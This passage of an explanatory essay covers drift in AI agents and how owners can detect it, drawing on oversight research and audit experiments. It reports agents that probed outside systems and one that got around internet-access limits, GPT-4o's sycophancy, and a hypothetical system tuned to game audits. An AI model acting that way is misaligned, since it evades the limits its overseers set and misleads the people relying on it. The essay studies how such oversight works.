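An agent that adapts through memory or a growing conversation has no such date. Suppose the retailer's agent keeps notes on past claims and uses them to decide new ones. One note records that a customer with several returns was dishonest, and a later note turns this into a general suspicion. The software is the same in December as in March, so a list of releases would not show the change. If each branch of the company has its own agent with its own notes, staff at one branch can't easily tell whether the others have seen the same change.

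Restoring an earlier model would not help either, because the notes would remain. Deleting all the notes would remove the suspicion, but also everything useful the agent had learned. The retailer could save a dated copy of the notes every week, so that it would at least have earlier versions to compare.

Part of the sycophancy may have been of this kind. OpenAI reports that users' stored memories made it worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that they increased sycophancy in general. Returning everyone to the old model would not necessarily have removed the part that came from memories.

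However, releasing a system in versions doesn't guarantee that drift will produce a visible event. In the year before the rollback, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. If the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 20% in one release, many users will notice. If it rises by one percentage point in each of ten releases, every version will seem much like the last, and a company that compares each version only with the one before may approve all ten. The retailer's monthly tuning poses this second problem, even though its versions are numbered.

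### Pauses that followed incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI companies paused work on a larger scale after agents had broken into or probed outside computer systems during tests and training. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped some of its security tests and paused higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused more of the work on its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Like the GPT-4o rollback, each pause followed an incident that people could name and date. This is consistent with the idea that organizations need an event before they correct themselves, but a few cases cannot prove it. Companies may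 also make corrections without any incident and never announce them, so the public record would not include them.

### How supervision changes with experience

ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users who might notice a change. Inside a company, noticing one may depend on the few people who supervise an agent, so it matters how closely they watch after months of good results. The best records of this supervision come from programming, where agents write code and run commands on a developer's computer.

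Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the logs of Claude Code, its programming agent. By default at the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could let it approve everything automatically. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The two studies found these changes:

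| Measure | Less experience | More experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |
| Reviews that approved the agent's code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the Claude Code logs, experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something seems wrong. If that's right, users can automate more without supervising less.

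Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and some may have changed a default setting they found annoying. The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. The study covered people who signed up since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was using Claude Code several times a day.

The reasons users interrupted are more relevant to drift than the rate. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These problems show up within a single session, so a developer who is good at catching them might still miss a standard that shifts slightly from one month to the next. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test, and that supervision may develop differently where checking the work takes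 as much expertise as doing it. Deciding whether a refund claim is valid is closer to that kind of work than to software.

The code reviews are more worrying because approvals of agents' code rose while comments fell. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had probably become used to approving this code and were inspecting it less. They found that approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell between January and June 2025, so reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient about everything.

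But it doesn't rule out the simplest alternative, that the agents' code got better. Better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments for the agents alone. The researchers had no direct measure of quality and acknowledge that they can't exclude this. Approval seemed to follow a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts somewhat against a general improvement in the code. However, each reviewer gained experience as the year went on, so the two are hard to separate. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which may mean that reviewers had more work waiting.

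A high approval rate is ambiguous in the same way. According to Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so careful users would approve most of them too. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, whereas a request to run one command may reveal little about its purpose. People may therefore be more likely to notice a wrong aim in a plan than in a long series of separate actions, though they also reject plans for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another method.

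In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most of these requests with an automated check in new sessions on several of its plans. The check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that affect systems outside the user's own. An agent might slowly change how it weighs cost against fairness without ever taking such an action. Automatic approval is also a weaker sign of a user's trust from then on, because many people will have it without choosing it.

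Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code may still approve its actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. The answers are self-reported, the sample was not meant to represent all developers, and the survey can't show whether anyone missed a harmful action as a result.

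The distinction matters because some actions can't be seen in the finished work. A refund supervisor might read every letter before it goes out, yet approve the agent's request to update its notes on suspicious customers without much thought. The letters would be as polite and accurate as before, but the new notes would lead the agent to refuse different customers.

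## Trials of oversight that does not wait for a failure

The AI companies that rolled back a model or paused training in 2025 and 2026 acted after something had visibly gone wrong. An owner could instead inspect a system at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has complained. Governments have long used both approaches, and one large experiment compared them.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

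*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations itself. For example, it reads documents, commissions scientific studies, observes agencies in the field and holds hearings, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to monitor agencies, and acts when they complain. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still includes the distinction.

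McCubbins and Schwartz defended fire alarms, although patrols may sound more responsible. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) summarises their argument. Patrols are expensive, and members of Congress find it hard to judge what officials are doing. Letting outsiders report violations is more efficient, and officials who expect complaints may behave better. A Congress that waits for complaints has therefore not necessarily given up its duty. Similarly, a retailer that relies on complaints gets its customers to look for errors for free, while an auditor would spend most of the day on claims that the system had handled correctly.

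The argument works well if the people harmed can see the harm, know who caused it and have a reason to report it. In intelligence work, they usually can't see it. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) quotes a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who said that journalists had exposed the problems at the Walter Reed military hospital. Few journalists or interest groups can watch an intelligence agency like this. Patients whom the health-cost algorithm ranked too low couldn't see the harm either.

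People also have no reason to report errors in their favour. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on benefit agencies, whose clients complain when an official refuses a benefit but not when an official grants one by mistake. If the retailer relied on complaints, it would probably learn of drift toward refusing refunds before it learned of drift toward paying them too freely.

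Even drift toward refusal can escape notice, because some customers complain more than others. Suppose 20% of customers complain after a wrong refusal of a large claim, but only 2% after a wrong refusal of a small one. If the system wrongly refuses 100 large claims in March, the retailer receives 20 complaints. If it wrongly refuses 500 small claims in December, the retailer receives only 10, even though wrong refusals have increased fivefold. Tuning the system for the lowest cost per case could easily have this effect unintentionally, because complaints cost money to handle.

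Too many alarms are also a problem. Cameron and Gordon discuss judges on US appeals courts, whose dissents can alert the Supreme Court to a decision that departs from its doctrine. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Supreme Court starts to ignore the dissents. Refund managers know that some complaints come from people trying to cheat, so they may come to discount all of them. Complaints can also distort the work of the people being investigated. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, argues that external monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. A refund clerk who faces an inquiry after every complaint might pay invalid claims to avoid one.

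Despite these weaknesses, overseers have their own reasons to wait for an alarm. Grossman and Simon point out that members of Congress win public attention by correcting a known failure, whereas nobody hears about a failure they prevented. A manager who pays for a year of audits that find nothing has similar trouble justifying the expense at budget time.

### An experiment with village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested both kinds of oversight in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using money from a national programme. The average project cost about $8,900. Some of this money tended to go missing, usually because officials claimed to have bought more material or paid for more labour than they had.

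Before construction started, Olken had 283 of the villages told that the government's audit agency was certain to audit their project. The other 325 had the usual audit chance of about 4%. He assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other, because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other. The auditors would read out their results at an open village meeting, so officials risked public embarrassment. In rare cases, they also risked prosecution.

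Separately, Olken tried to increase monitoring by the villagers. In some villages, his team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. In others, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of the team read a summary of the answers at the meeting.

To find out how much money was missing, engineers dug ten holes at random places in each finished road and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village had reported. He also had four short test roads built to measure how much material disappears without theft, because some sand always blows away or sinks in.

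| Treatment | Spending measured | Missing without it | Missing with it | Estimated change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | Road | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 (p = .058) |
| Certain audit | Road and related works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | −9.1 (p = .034) |
| Invitations | Road | 25.2% | 23.0% | −2.1 (p = .56) |
| Invitations and comment forms | Road | 25.2% | 22.8% | −2.2 (p = .46) |
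| Invitations | Unskilled labour on the road | 36.9% | 18.0% | −18.7 (p = .058) |

Guaranteed audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third. When Olken compared villages only within the groups he had used for random assignment, the reduction for roads alone fell to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. It remained at nine points when he included the related works.

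Monitoring by villagers had little effect on average, even though they took part. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed comment forms per meeting. But only about 3% of meetings led to serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, and the comment forms raised that share by just 1.5 percentage points.

The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which accounted for far more of the budget. Olken's explanation is that a worker who spoke up could recover his own pay, while a thicker layer of rock would benefit the whole village, so each person could leave the matter to someone else. Lack of information seems a less likely reason, since villagers' suspicions matched overcharging for materials better than they matched missing wages. Like the workers, the retailer's customers have a reason to argue about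 their own refunds but little reason to investigate the company's refusal rate.

Who handed out the comment forms also mattered. When schools distributed them, missing spending fell by roughly five to nine points, though not all of these estimates were statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government distributed them, missing spending didn't fall, and the comments were more favourable. A retailer would probably see something similar if it let its refund department choose which customers receive a satisfaction survey.

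Each audit cost $335 and reduced missing spending by about $468. Olken estimates a net benefit of about $245 per village after allowing for villagers' time, the cost of raising taxes and the longer life of a properly built road. He suggests that a lower chance of an audit might offer better value, because each additional audit costs about the same but may have less effect on behaviour.

### Deterrence and detection

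The audits seem to have worked mainly through deterrence. Some villages had audits both during and after construction, and others only afterwards, once the engineers had measured the road. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups, so he credits the threat of an audit rather than any corrections the auditors demanded. The audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced an election within two years.

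Announcing an audit would not change how a refund system decides claims, because software does not face elections. The eight-point reduction is therefore a poor guide to what audits would achieve with software. The threat of an audit could still influence the people around the system. A manager who knows that outsiders will re-decide a few hundred claims in June may hesitate in May to approve a harsher version.

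The retailer could also tune the system on the audit results, which would give it a kind of artificial fear. But the system might then get better only at what auditors check. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, and the auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken suspects that officials replaced one form of corruption with another, though he notes that they may have hired relatives to do better work. A refund system tuned to pass an audit of refusals might similarly start delaying claims instead of refusing them.

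Detection doesn't depend on fear, so it has a better chance of carrying over to software, but the experiment's evidence on detection is less encouraging than its main result. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as an incorrectly kept ledger or a missing receipt. Findings were so common that they were little help in identifying who was stealing. The auditors' grades for paperwork were more useful. Within a subdistrict, a village that scored one standard deviation better on paperwork had 5.5 points less missing spending. The grades for the physical state of the road had no clear relationship with the missing money.

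Software should be easier to audit than a village road project, because an auditor can resubmit an old claim to see whether the answer has changed but can't repeat the construction of a road.

### Sampled review and scheduled re-approval

*Auditing Executive Discretion* proposes sampled review of decisions by government officials. Courts reviewing these decisions tend to apply the same degree of deference to every case of a given kind, which makes it easier for officials to manipulate decisions subtly or leave mistakes uncorrected. The article suggests borrowing from class actions and government fraud cases, where courts sometimes decide a sample of claims. Sampling might have helped with Robodebt, a scheme that continued despite rulings for individual claimants. The article proposes a framework but doesn't report a trial, so it gives no detection rate.

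Simple probability gives a rough idea of what the retailer could expect. Suppose that 2% of the system's decisions were wrong refusals when managers first approved it, and the figure has since risen to 4%. Staff periodically re-decide a random sample of claims and raise an alarm if they find more errors than chance would easily explain. With 200 claims and an alarm at eight errors, they would detect the doubling about 55% of the time. If the rate were still 2%, they would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. With 800 claims and an alarm at 24 errors, they would detect the doubling more than 90% of the time, with slightly fewer false alarms. At ten minutes a claim, the smaller sample takes about 33 hours and the larger one 133.

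These figures assume that the staff always recognise a wrong refusal, but careful people disagree about some claims, and the retailer needs to know how often. It could have two people decide the same 200 claims independently. If they disagree on 6% of them, the same rate of disagreement between staff and the system is no evidence of drift. Olken's test roads served a similar purpose by allowing him to tell theft from ordinary loss.

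The retailer could also make the system's permission to operate expire, so that managers must renew it after each review. If the weekly loss from drift grows by $1,000 each week and each review detects and fully corrects the drift, reviewing every 13 weeks instead of every 26 would reduce the loss per half-year from $338,000 to $169,000. The extra review would cost about $4,000 in staff time at $30 an hour. However, the drift would be only half as large at each review, and therefore harder to detect.

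It would take less work to keep 500 claims from the month of the first approval and run every new version of the system on them. If the original version paid 40 claims that the latest version refuses, a person needs to examine only those 40. Charting the number of such claims for each version would show a slow trend that comparisons with the previous month would miss. The old claims would gradually become less typical, though, and they would no longer be a useful test if engineers tuned the system on them.

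These calculations show that a modest amount of checking could detect a large departure, but not whether managers would act if they saw the number rise from 5 to 40. They might decide that the new version was better at catching fraud.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Re-deciding claims works because a competent person can judge a claim soon after the system does. Medical predictions are harder to check. A hospital might use software that estimates which patients will develop kidney failure within a year. The hospital could monitor the software's input data, its predictions, or what happens to the patients.

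If the laboratory changes the units in which it reports a blood test, a check on incoming data could reveal the problem the same day. But the check could also give a false alarm when a new clinic sends the hospital older patients, even if the software predicts their illnesses well. It would miss prediction errors caused by a new drug that changes which patients develop kidney failure, because the incoming data would look the same as before. The hospital would find those errors only by comparing predictions with outcomes, and the full results would take a year to arrive.

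For the retailer, the corresponding outcome might be whether refused customers stop shopping there, which could take six months to show. In the earlier example of steadily growing drift, a chart of re-decided claims raised an alarm in week 24, after a loss of $288,000. If the same information arrived 26 weeks late, the alarm would come in week 50, after a loss of about $1.25 million.

Some outcomes never become clear. If doctors treat the patients the software flags and the treatment works, a correct warning looks like a false one. If nobody tests the patients it passes over, some of its misses may never enter the records. The hospital could test a random sample of those patients, just as the retailer could reconsider a random sample of refusals. This would cost money and inconvenience people, most of them healthy, but no amount of data about the patients who were already tested can replace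 it.

### What an inspector has to measure

Regular inspection doesn't guarantee that inspectors will ask the right questions. Grossman and Simon report that Congress had mixed success with its own regular oversight of the intelligence agencies. Even in closed hearings, the Senate committee often dealt with past problems instead of looking for new ones. One former senator said that intelligence officials "answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions."

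Inspectors also need some power over what they inspect. Grossman and Simon describe how the congressional committees that oversaw intelligence knew its secrets but could not withhold funds, while the committees that controlled the money usually didn't know the secrets. The retailer could have the same problem if an audit team found the drift but only the finance department could suspend the system.

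But authority is of no use if the inspection relies on a measure the system already satisfies. Indonesian villages had to report spending that exactly matched the money they had received, so an inspector who compared only those two totals would have found nothing missing, however often he came. Olken found the missing money because his engineers measured the roads themselves.

The retailer's cost per case is like the village's balanced total. A review of refusals is closer to digging up the road, but only if the reviewers decide each claim by what the owners wanted, before they see the system's answer. If they work from guidelines that managers have updated to match the system's recent decisions, they will agree with nearly all of its refusals, and the system will pass even if it has drifted from what the owners wanted.
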